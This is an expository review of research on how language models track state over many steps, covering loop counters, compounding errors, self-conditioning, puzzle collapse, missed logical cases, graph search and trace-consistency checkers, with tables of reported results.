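A model can give the correct output without going through a loop the right number of times, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogicIF*, checked both. They turned 426 programs into detailed instructions in ordinary language and added counters to record, for example, how many times a loop ran. The models had to carry out the instructions in text, without seeing the code or using tools. An instruction counted as followed only if the output and all the counters were right on every test input (about seven per instruction).

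| Model | Outputs right | Counters right | Both right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 89% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 89% | 80% | 76% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning off | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 37% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 20% | 15% | 9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet got every output right but at least one counter wrong on about 18% of the instructions, and GPT-5 did so on about 8%. Both models made these errors even though Zhang and colleagues had removed test inputs on which any counter reached 50, which kept the counts low.

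In one trace in the collection, the model skips the last pass of a loop. The list has eight numbers, in positions 0 to 7, and the model is told to start at position 7 and work down. At each position, it must combine the number with a running value using the bitwise operation XOR, add one to a counter and then check whether it has reached position 0. If it hasn't, it must move down by one. The model processes positions 7 to 1 correctly, moves to position 0 and stops without processing the number there. It reports 7 operations instead of 8 and an output of 21 instead of 24.

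That missing pass accounts for the whole error, since combining 21 with 13, the number at position 0, gives 24. Eight positions have only seven moves between them, and the model stopped after the seventh. The wording may have contributed, because the instruction first describes a loop that continues until the position becomes zero, and only the detailed steps make clear that the number there still needs processing. But unclear wording cannot explain most of the failures, because human experts judged that 97% of the instructions fully and correctly described the code.

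In three other traces, the output is right although a counter is wrong:

- **A missing call:** A procedure follows pointers from item to item and should call itself again for each one. Near the end, the trace reads the last pointer and returns its target without making the final call. It reports 12 calls instead of 13.
- **A value read at the wrong time:** A program repeatedly removes an entry from a collection and then adds new ones. The instruction is to record the collection's largest size just after each removal. The trace records it after the additions and reports 3 instead of 2.
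- **A wrong level:** A procedure splits a list of four items into halves and then splits each half again. Both halves are at the same level, but the trace places the second one level deeper than the first. It reports a depth of 5 instead of 3.

The mistake did not affect the output in any of these cases. The extra call would have returned the same item, and the program does not use the recorded size or depth for anything else. A wrong counter is therefore evidence of a mistake in the trace, but the mistake may affect only the bookkeeping.

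Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help sort the failures into five types. The most common were errors in executing loops, branches or calls; incorrect updates to stored values; and misunderstood instructions. Incorrect updates made up 39% of Claude 4 Sonnet's failures. The types overlap. For example, the trace with the missing last pass is listed as an error in the order of steps, but it could equally count as a loop error.

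Models followed complex instructions less reliably than simple ones. Zhang and colleagues scored complexity by nesting depth, the number of function calls, the number of branches and loops, and code length. GPT-5 succeeded on 91% of the easiest third of instructions and 74% of the hardest third. Abdollahi and colleagues found the reverse for branches and loops. The programs on which models failed had fewer possible paths on average than those on which they succeeded (2.8 against 4.1). The inputs may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues removed very large numbers, so the remaining difficulty came mostly from program structure. In the other study, models could fail on even a simple program if its inputs included extreme numbers.

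As with list lookup, training improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues generated another 27,324 instructions and used them to train a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when both the output and the counters were correct. Its score on a smaller version of the benchmark rose by 16.7 percentage points. The experiment does not show how much of this gain depended on rewarding correct counters, rather than on practice with the outputs alone.

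The models in these tables date from 2025, but intermediate values remained difficult in a newer test. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) asked models for either a program's final output or the values of its variables at a chosen point during the run. The best configuration correctly predicted 93% of outputs on shorter inputs and 77% on longer ones. It scored below 66% on both tasks that asked for intermediate values.

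## How errors grow with the number of steps

One wrong value in a loop or a running count can make every later value wrong. Longer chains of steps give a model more chances to make such an error, so accuracy on whole chains would fall with length even if every step were equally reliable. Comparing measured accuracy with the accuracy expected at a constant error rate shows whether individual steps also become less reliable as chains get longer.

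### The constant-error model

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever came before. The chance that n steps in a row are all right is then

P(no error in n steps) = p^n

The formula for pass^k has the same form, with separate attempts in place of steps. To find the length at which the chance of an error-free chain drops to a level s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

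n = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% length is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 95% success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% length is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to single-step accuracy but makes the 50% length about ten times as long.

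The formula p^n assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. It overestimates the chance of success if accuracy declines along the chain, and underestimates it if errors cluster in some runs or the model corrects them. Suppose half of all runs contain no errors and the other half have 98% accuracy per step. The average accuracy is 99%, but 57% of 100-step runs are error-free, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Corrections can matter even more. If a model with 99% accuracy per step corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chain length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693.

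### A running sum over many turns

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one or more words, and the model must add their numbers to a running sum that starts at zero. In one example, "alarm" has the number 88 and "coach" has −31, so the sum after both is 57.

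They scored the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updated its own previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. If a model reports 56 instead of 57 and then correctly adds 10 to get 66, the second answer counts as correct for turn accuracy but the run counts as failed for task accuracy.

In the main experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The user named one word per turn, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models in each family stayed accurate for more turns.

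The first turn is a poor guide to the difficulty of later ones, because adding a number to zero only requires looking it up. Turn accuracy kept falling as the runs grew longer. This is better evidence of a decline than the early failures, because a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would also bring task accuracy down to 50% after 15 turns.

The models did both lookup and addition almost perfectly over long runs when they did not have to remember a sum. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to maintain the sum, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models therefore seem to have difficulty keeping the state correct while doing something else. Claude Sonnet 5 similarly lost counting capacity when it had to follow a pointer chain in the same prompt.

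### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They measured accuracy at turn 100 in every condition, so the context length was the same.

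Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the planted history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors once its context contains its own earlier errors. Turn accuracy gives credit for a correct update to a wrong sum, so wrong sums carrying forward do not explain the effect.

Errors in the history also lowered the accuracy of the larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters and were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because of the same ability that lets models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A model that continues patterns well will also continue a pattern of wrong answers. This explanation fits the experiment, although a history with a very high share of planted errors may look more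 like a demonstration of a different task than a natural run of mistakes.

Turning reasoning on removed the effect in Qwen3. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the system deletes the traces of earlier turns, so the model works on each turn from scratch. Sinha and colleagues found that the traces did not refer back to earlier answers, so those answers had little chance to influence the next one.

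Two further experiments suggest that what remains in the context matters. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps, with the earlier steps left in the context, still showed self-conditioning. Models without reasoning lasted longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the next step needs only the latest total from earlier turns, but it would fail on a task that depends on older information.

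Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption, but it cannot make the first error come sooner, because until then the context contains no errors. It therefore does not explain why Qwen3 32B typically made its first mistake within 15 turns. After the first error, it helps explain why turn accuracy keeps falling, and it makes recovery less likely in tasks where the model could still correct itself.

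Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in descriptions of failed runs by AI agents. They estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% on the shopping task WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. These estimates are much less certain than the planted-history results because they include cases where an agent repeated a bad plan, and nobody tested whether a clean history would have helped.

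### Long runs in a single answer

A reasoning model can also carry out many steps within one answer. Sinha and colleagues gave each model increasingly long lists of words, each with a number, and found the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not add more than about six numbers. Reasoning models could add much longer lists. The last column shows the error rate that would produce each result if the rate were constant and errors were independent and never corrected.

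| Model | Numbers added at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The implied rates count only errors that survive to the final answer, so they exclude mistakes a model made and then corrected. The task is also easier to divide than a true chain, because a model can sum small groups separately and combine them. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the models multiplied two-by-two matrices, where order matters. Without written steps, the models could not multiply even two matrices, but with reasoning they again managed much longer sequences.

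### A 50% depth of 19 to 31 steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a much shorter limit. It tests 12 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the main task, the model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 elements into a target order by swapping neighbours, and write out the row after each swap. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, from 1 to 60. A program applies the model's swaps to the original row and checks whether they produce the target.

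Guo and colleagues use two measures to compare the written rows with the true ones. Step-to-first-error is the number of the first step at which the written row differs from the row that the model's own swaps produce. It locates the first wrong step automatically. The State-Space Jaccard measure (SSJ) compares all the distinct rows up to a given point:

SSJ = rows that appear in both sets / rows that appear in either set

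The table applies both measures to an example trace from the paper.

| Step | Elements swapped | Row in the trace | True row | SSJ |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Start | | 3 1 4 2 5 | 3 1 4 2 5 | 1 |
| 1 | First and second | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Second and third | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Third and fourth | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1 |

The first error is at step 2, where SSJ drops. It returns to 1 at step 3, although the row in the trace is still wrong, because both sets now contain the same four rows and SSJ ignores their order. This makes SSJ unreliable for short traces.

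Such coincidences should be rarer in long traces, where SSJ mostly reflects how early the model went wrong. If a 20-step trace goes wrong at step 13 and never matches again, 13 of 29 distinct rows appear in both sets, which gives an SSJ of 0.45. A low score therefore does not require many separate mistakes. Guo and colleagues report that the average SSJ fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50.

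To explain the decline, Guo and colleagues replace the constant error rate with one that rises along the trace:

error rate at step d = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ controls how fast the rate rises, and L is the number of steps over which they assume attention can still retrieve the state accurately. Adding up the error rates over d steps gives an approximate upper limit on the chance of an error-free trace:

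P(no error in d steps) ≤ exp(−ε₀d − γd² / 2L)

For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues estimate ε₀ at 0.02 and γ / L at 0.001, so the error rate is 2% at the start and 4% at step 20. The limit on accuracy then falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with 34 if the error rate stayed at 2%. They call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the Deterministic Horizon. Across the 12 models, its measured value ranged from 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini.

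In the traces, the error rate after a correct step was 3.1%. At a constant rate of 3.1% per step, the chance of having made no errors falls to 50% after 22 steps, so a 50% depth of 22 does not by itself show that errors become more frequent. Constant and rising error rates produce differently shaped curves of accuracy against number of steps.

| Depth | Constant 3.1% error rate | Rising error rate | GPT-4o's accuracy |
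|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| 30 | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| 50 | 21% | 11% | below 10% beyond this depth |

The rising error rate fits GPT-4o's accuracy better than the constant rate, partly because Guo and colleagues fitted it to that data. When they fitted a constant rate to the same data, it explained 71% of the variation, against 89% for the rising rate. A more flexible curve did slightly better still, so the data support some acceleration but don't establish that the error rate rises in a straight line.

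After a wrong step, the error rate was 8.9%, 2.87 times the rate after a correct step. This resembles self-conditioning within a single trace, but it is weaker evidence than the planted histories. Errors may be more common in weaker models, on harder problems and at later steps, so one error could predict another without causing it.

### How far to trust the horizon

Guo and colleagues treat the horizon as a rough range, not an exact constant for each model, for three reasons. First, the data determine only the ratio γ / L, so the separate values of 0.15 and 150 are assumptions. Second, they estimated the error rates from overall accuracy, but the formula requires rates measured after error-free histories. Third, the formula limits the chance of an error-free trace, whereas the horizon measures how often the final row is right. The two differ if a model repairs an error or if its swaps are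 right despite a wrong row in the trace.

Guo and colleagues ran o3 and o3-mini at medium reasoning effort and capped visible output at 8,192 tokens, which may also have lowered some results. Some answers to the deepest problems may have failed because they reached the cap. Deeper problems also tended to have longer rows, so the main task's results can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more state.

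Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Llama 3.3 70B has a 50% depth of 28, against 22 for GPT-4o, but it solved fewer of the problems deeper than 20 (24.6% against 28.3%). Of those problems, 43% have depths of 21 to 30. If Llama solved about half of these, it could have solved only about 6% of the problems deeper than 30. Its accuracy would have to drop sharply just beyond depth 30, which does not fit the gradual decline in the error model.

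Guo and colleagues argue that the limit is architectural and that attention becomes too diffuse as the trace grows. In five open-weight models, accuracy was lower when attention was more diffuse, but both change with depth. Guo and colleagues calculate that the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to attention shifting away from the tokens that hold the state, but they did not measure this shift.

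They also found that shrinking Llama 3.3 70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed its horizon. This is unsurprising, because its traces averaged about 1,400 tokens.

A training experiment gives the architectural claim some support. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct traces, which raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points at depths up to 10 but only 0.9 points beyond depth 20. An experiment with one small model and 5,000 examples cannot establish a limit for transformers in general, and training did improve backward list lookup, which had also looked like a fixed weakness.

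### Failing to find a path and failing to track a state

The published prompt for the main task asks the model to find a sequence of swaps rather than carry out a given one. A model could therefore track every row correctly and still fail to reach the target. Depth is the length of the shortest solution, but the model may take a longer route, so a horizon of 22 does not mean the model can execute only 22 steps.

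Guo and colleagues classified 2,847 failed traces, which makes it possible to estimate how often this happened.

| Failure | What happens in the trace | All depths | Depth up to 10 | Depth over 40 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State transposition | Elements end up in the wrong positions | 35% | 42% | 31% |
| Misapplied operation | The model carries out an intended step incorrectly | 27% | 31% | 24% |
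| Premature ending | The model declares success before reaching the target | 21% | 18% | 23% |
| Circular reasoning | The model keeps returning to earlier states | 11% | 5% | 14% |
| Hallucination | The model writes a state that cannot exist | 6% | 4% | 8% |

Transposed, misapplied and impossible states are clearly tracking errors, and they make up 68% of the failures. A model can go round in circles without making a tracking error, and it could stop too early because it misread a state or because it abandoned the search. Up to 32% of the failures may therefore come from the search for a solution. This share rises from 23% on the shallowest problems to 37% on the deepest.

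Guo and colleagues took similar numbers of traces from each range of depths, so the percentages do not show how common each failure is overall. The composition of the sample is unclear. They describe drawing up to 30 traces from each of 96 combinations of model and task, for a total of 2,880 before exclusions. But only four of the 12 models ran the three real-world tasks, which leaves at most 72 combinations and 2,160 traces.

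Other tasks in the same study should involve less search. In one, the model follows an automaton through a series of inputs, and GPT-4o's 50% depth was 21, close to its result on the swaps. In another, it tracks the variables in a Python program, and its 50% depth was 19. If the prompts for these tasks asked only for the final state, GPT-4o did have trouble tracking states.

The limit of about 30 steps does not apply to newer models on simpler tasks. In Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were still usually right after 320 inputs to a four-state automaton. Guo and colleagues tested different models, on automata with up to 16 states, but a gap of more than tenfold is hard to reconcile with a general limit near 30 steps.

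Guo et al. and Sinha et al. both tested DeepSeek-R1, so comparing its results in the two studies removes most of the difference between models. Its 50% depth on the swaps was 29, yet it could add more than 100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Addition requires tracking a single number, the running sum, while the swaps require tracking the order of 16 elements, which has about 21 trillion possibilities. The number of steps a model can manage therefore depends heavily on how much state it must carry and on whether it must also choose the steps.

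### Collapse on puzzles

The best-known evidence that reasoning models fail on long problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tests models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces must change places, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the model moves a group across a river by boat, with restrictions on who may stay together. In Blocks World, it rearranges stacks of blocks.

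A simulator checked every move. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes. They allowed each model up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 answers per puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds of model dropped to nearly zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

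The positions of first errors do not fit a constant error rate. If every move carried the same risk, the first error would come after about the same number of moves in every puzzle long enough to contain it. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the first error in Tower of Hanoi typically came around move 40 to 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. With 12 disks, it sometimes came before move 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move puzzle with five disks, but it failed on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, making its first error as early as move 4. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

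Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for two of the puzzles, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. They conclude that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding them. The evidence is stronger for Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm generates the moves directly. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so a model that follows it still has to search.

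### Replies to the puzzle results

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, attributes much of the collapse to the design of the experiment. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke containing many mistakes and that people had wrongly taken it for a serious rebuttal. Some of its objections still hold, so they are worth assessing separately.

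The most damaging criticism is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. This does not change the main result, because most models already failed with three pairs.

Lawsen also argued that long move lists run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But accuracy collapsed at eight or nine disks, where the list needs only about 2,600 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models chose to stop early, citing an output that included a statement about stopping to avoid excessive length. Stopping early may explain some failures, but not an illegal move near the start of the list. The revised paper also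 drops the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Another objection uses the constant-error model. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens and each is right with probability 99.99%, the chance that all are right is 37%. At 99.9% per token, it is below 0.005%. Lawsen rejects the claim that this calculation proves a basic limit, because it assumes that a model cannot notice its limitations and adapt. The calculation also treats every token as equally likely to be wrong, although many tokens in a move list are brackets and commas that a model can easily predict.

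Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random choices between tokens caused the errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness. On Tower of Hanoi, its accuracy dropped to zero at eight disks, compared with 18% under normal sampling. On Blocks World, it failed with four blocks, where sampling had given 44%. Random sampling therefore did not cause the collapse. The exact sizes at which the model failed matter less, because these puzzles have one starting position per size. At temperature zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so one bad choice can make accuracy drop to zero.

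Lawsen asked several models, including the newer Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. The models evidently knew the procedure, which supports Sinha and colleagues' view that the failures on this puzzle are failures of execution. The test does not show that the models could write out all 32,767 moves. It also does not explain the errors on River Crossing, which began within a few moves and are more likely to come from misapplied rules or a failed search than from the number of steps.

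## Missed cases and contradictions in logical reasoning

Logic problems often leave several possibilities open after a step, whereas a running sum or a list of swaps has only one correct state. A model must keep each possibility until a rule excludes it. If the model drops one too early, every later step can still look sound.

### Inconsistent statements and unsupported conclusions

An assignment gives a value to every unknown in a problem. A set of statements is inconsistent if no assignment makes all of them true. The simplest case is a contradiction between two statements, but an inconsistency can also involve three or more statements. For example, "Ana sits to the left of Ben", "Ben sits to the left of Cara" and "Cara sits to the left of Ana" cannot all be true of three people in a row, although any two of them can. A checker that compares statements only in pairs would miss this inconsistency.

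A conclusion follows from a set of rules if no assignment makes the rules true and the conclusion false, that is, if the rules are inconsistent with the conclusion's negation. Logic solvers search for an assignment that satisfies a set of formulas, so they can test any claim with two searches, one with the claim added to the rules and one with its negation added.

| Rules plus the claim | Rules plus its negation | Verdict |
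|---|---|---|
| An assignment exists | None exists | The claim follows |
| None exists | An assignment exists | The claim is false |
| An assignment exists | An assignment exists | The rules leave the claim open |
| None exists | None exists | The rules are themselves inconsistent |

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) gives an example of the last row. A small model trained to use a solver received twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people. It found that neither the claim nor its negation could be true, then tested the premises alone and confirmed that they were inconsistent.

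An invented seating puzzle shows what a missed case looks like. Ana, Ben and Cara sit in three chairs, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Ana is not in chair 2, and Ben sits somewhere to the left of Cara. Who is in chair 2? A model might write the following.

1. Ana is not in chair 2, so she is in chair 1.
2. Ben is to the left of Cara, so Ben is in chair 2 and Cara is in chair 3.
3. Answer: Ben.

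This trace contains no contradiction, because the arrangement Ana, Ben, Cara makes every line true and obeys both rules. But Ana could also sit in chair 3, which gives Ben, Cara, Ana. The rules don't determine whether Ben or Cara is in chair 2, so the answer is wrong.

Line 1 is an invalid step because its conclusion does not follow from the rules. Line 2 does follow if Ana is in chair 1. The trace would contain a contradiction only if it also put someone else, such as Cara, in chair 2.

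Answers to separate questions can also be incompatible even when neither trace contains a contradiction. Suppose the model answers in one conversation that Ben is in chair 2 and in another that Ana is in chair 3. Each answer fits one of the two permitted arrangements, but neither arrangement fits both. A checker has to test both answers together against the rules to find the problem.

### Cases missed and cases wrongly added

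*HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems from Fudan University and Tencent, measures how often current models lose track of the possibilities. Students wrote 228 short problems, and a team of AI agents, without solving them, made them harder by adding branches, distracting information and questions with several valid answers.

Two other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then separately translated each finished problem into variables and constraints. Logic solvers computed the answers from these translations. A human expert, helped by an AI agent, compared both translations with the original text and had faulty ones repaired. The researchers released a problem only if the two translations gave the same answers.

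Even when the two translations agreed from the start, both needed correction 27% of the time. The translators are also the two highest-scoring models on the benchmark, so any shared misreading that survived the review would favour them in the scoring.

The main set has 195 problems with 922 questions, and a model counts as solving a problem only if it answers every question about it correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the questions correctly but solved only 77.6% of the problems. In 70% of the problems it failed, it got one question wrong.

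The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort the wrong answers into nine categories. The last column gives each category's lowest and highest share of errors among the seven models tested.

| Category | What goes wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---:|
| Missed cases | The model omits valid possibilities | 23–50% |
| Added cases | It includes possibilities that the rules exclude | 12–27% |
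| Misread rules | It misunderstands a rule, person, time or condition | 12–26% |
| Possible and necessary | It confuses "can" with "must", or "some" with "all" | 4–10% |
| Counting | It finds the right cases but counts or combines them wrongly | 4–8% |
| Level of the answer | It confuses single items with sets of items | 3–6% |
| Final wording | It has the right content but writes the answer wrongly | 3–6% |
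| Hypothetical scope | It mixes the original facts with those of a "what if" question | 1–4% |
| Unclear | The material does not show the cause | 1–6% |

Missed and added cases together account for 50% to 64% of each model's errors. Six of the seven models missed cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added them, which suggests they rule out possibilities too early. The seventh, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the two errors about equally often.

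These shares depend partly on the questions, many of which ask for a list or a count of cases. The shares also don't show how often each model missed cases. If the classified errors are typical of all wrong answers, GPT-5.6 Sol missed cases on about 1.7% of the questions and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro on about 12%.

To see whether more cases cause more errors, the researchers split the listing and counting questions by the size of the correct answer. They classed an answer as large if it was a list of more than six cases or a count above 12.

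| Model | Problems solved | Missed cases (share of errors) | Added cases (share of errors) | Error rate on large answers relative to small ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 23% | 27% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 42% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 50% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 45% | 16% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 44% | 18% | about 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 41% | 17% | 2.3 |
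| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 44% | 17% | 1.9 |

Four models made more errors on large answers than on small ones, while the two best models made fewer. A longer list alone evidently doesn't make those two lose track. They may have done better on large answers because the size of an answer is only a rough measure of the work a problem requires. A problem with two valid arrangements may require a model to exclude thousands of others, whereas one with twenty may have loose rules that are easy to apply.

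A harder set of 100 problems links the possibilities so that a model cannot divide them into independent parts. Without tools, no model solved more than 16% of these problems.

### Omitted edges in graph search

Searching a graph also requires a model to keep several possibilities open. A graph consists of nodes (points) and edges (connections between them). If each edge stands for a rule of the form "if A, then B", finding a path from one node to another amounts to finding a proof.

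Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, varied two features of problems that require finding a path through a graph. The number of branches is the number of edges leaving the start node. The lookahead is the number of rounds of search needed to identify the correct first move, where each round goes one edge further. In a graph with the edges 5→4, 5→3, 4→1, 3→6 and 2→3, a model that must get from 5 to 6 has two branches, to 4 and to 3. The first round of search reaches 4 and 3, and the second shows that 3 leads to 6, so the lookahead is 2.

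On the hard part of the NLGraph benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 found a correct path in 96% of cases and o3-mini in 99%. Those graphs have many nodes, but their average lookahead is below two. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches. Every model's accuracy fell abruptly, generally at lookaheads between 100 and 200, and sooner when there were more branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, OpenAI's o3 solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of those with more.

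Accuracy fell sooner when the researchers wrote the edges as rules in ordinary language and asked only for the next step of a proof. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Accuracy levelled off near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, as it would if the models were guessing.

The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits and wrote less as the lookahead grew, so those limits do not explain the failures. The models failed even on chains without branches when the chains were long enough. But every model was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the edges in path order, so much of the difficulty seems to be finding the next edge in the list. Newer models may be better at this, since Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra could follow about 300 shuffled links in Dai and Fan's tests. Long searches are also uncommon. In two collections of real-world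 graphs, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile.

Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 failed DeepSeek-R1 traces by hand, all from graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. In half of them, the model wrongly concluded that no path existed, and in the other half it gave a wrong path. Some traces contained more than one error.

| Error in the trace | "No path" answers (of 20) | Wrong paths (of 20) |
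|---|---:|---:|
| Omits a listed edge at an intermediate node | 15 | 13 |
| Misses an edge from the start node | 5 | 3 |
| Invents an edge | 2 | 16 |

In one trace, the model considered the edge it needed and then wrote that "(860, 227) is not listed", although the prompt listed that edge. After such an omission, the model usually searched the remaining branch correctly and found no route to the goal among the edges it had kept. As in the seating puzzle, the later steps were consistent with each other, so only a comparison with the input would have revealed the error.

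Omissions matter more for a "no path" answer because it is a claim about every possible route. A checker can confirm a proposed path by looking up each of its edges, but to confirm that no path exists, it must check that the search left nothing out. The wrong paths more often contained invented edges, and 11 of those 20 traces both omitted an edge and invented one.

### How often traces contradict themselves

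Contradictions are harder to count than to define because most traces are in ordinary language. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step of a trace into logic, then uses the solver Z3 to check it against the earlier steps. The system marks a failed step as a contradiction if earlier statements rule it out, as ungrounded if it cannot find premises that support the step, and as untranslatable if it cannot express the step in logic.

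Feng and colleagues tested answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on puzzles with explicit rules (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last two columns are calculated from their published rates.

| Test | Answers correct | Traces that pass | Traces with correct answers that fail | Traces with wrong answers that pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 44% | 11% |
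| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 74% | 21% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 84% | 10% |

A trace that passes is more likely than average to have a correct answer, but failing is only weak evidence about the answer. Most failures came from ungrounded steps, so these figures greatly overstate the rate of contradictions. Some traces with correct answers fail because of real flaws, since a model can reach the right answer through a bad step. Others fail because of bad translations or premises that the system did not find.

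In one of the paper's examples, an unsupported step is mistaken for a contradiction. Charlie was born in 2005, and the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, so in 2023 Charlie is at most 18. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as contradicting this premise. But an age of 14 satisfies both statements, so they are consistent by the definition above. The step is ungrounded, and a contradiction would require another premise, such as a lower limit on Charlie's age.

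In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of a solver to look for contradictions that a trace leaves unresolved. They tested eight models on tasks that involve explaining evidence, such as diagnosing a patient or a computer fault. Traces that ended in wrong answers had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. This was the earliest sign of a wrong answer among the measures they studied.

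Contradictions in a trace are not yet a usable warning of a wrong answer, because the published comparison reports an average difference and not how many good traces a detector would flag. Salimi and colleagues checked samples of the judge model's output by hand but did not systematically measure its accuracy. They compared right and wrong answers within each dataset, but harder problems could still cause both more contradictions and more wrong answers.

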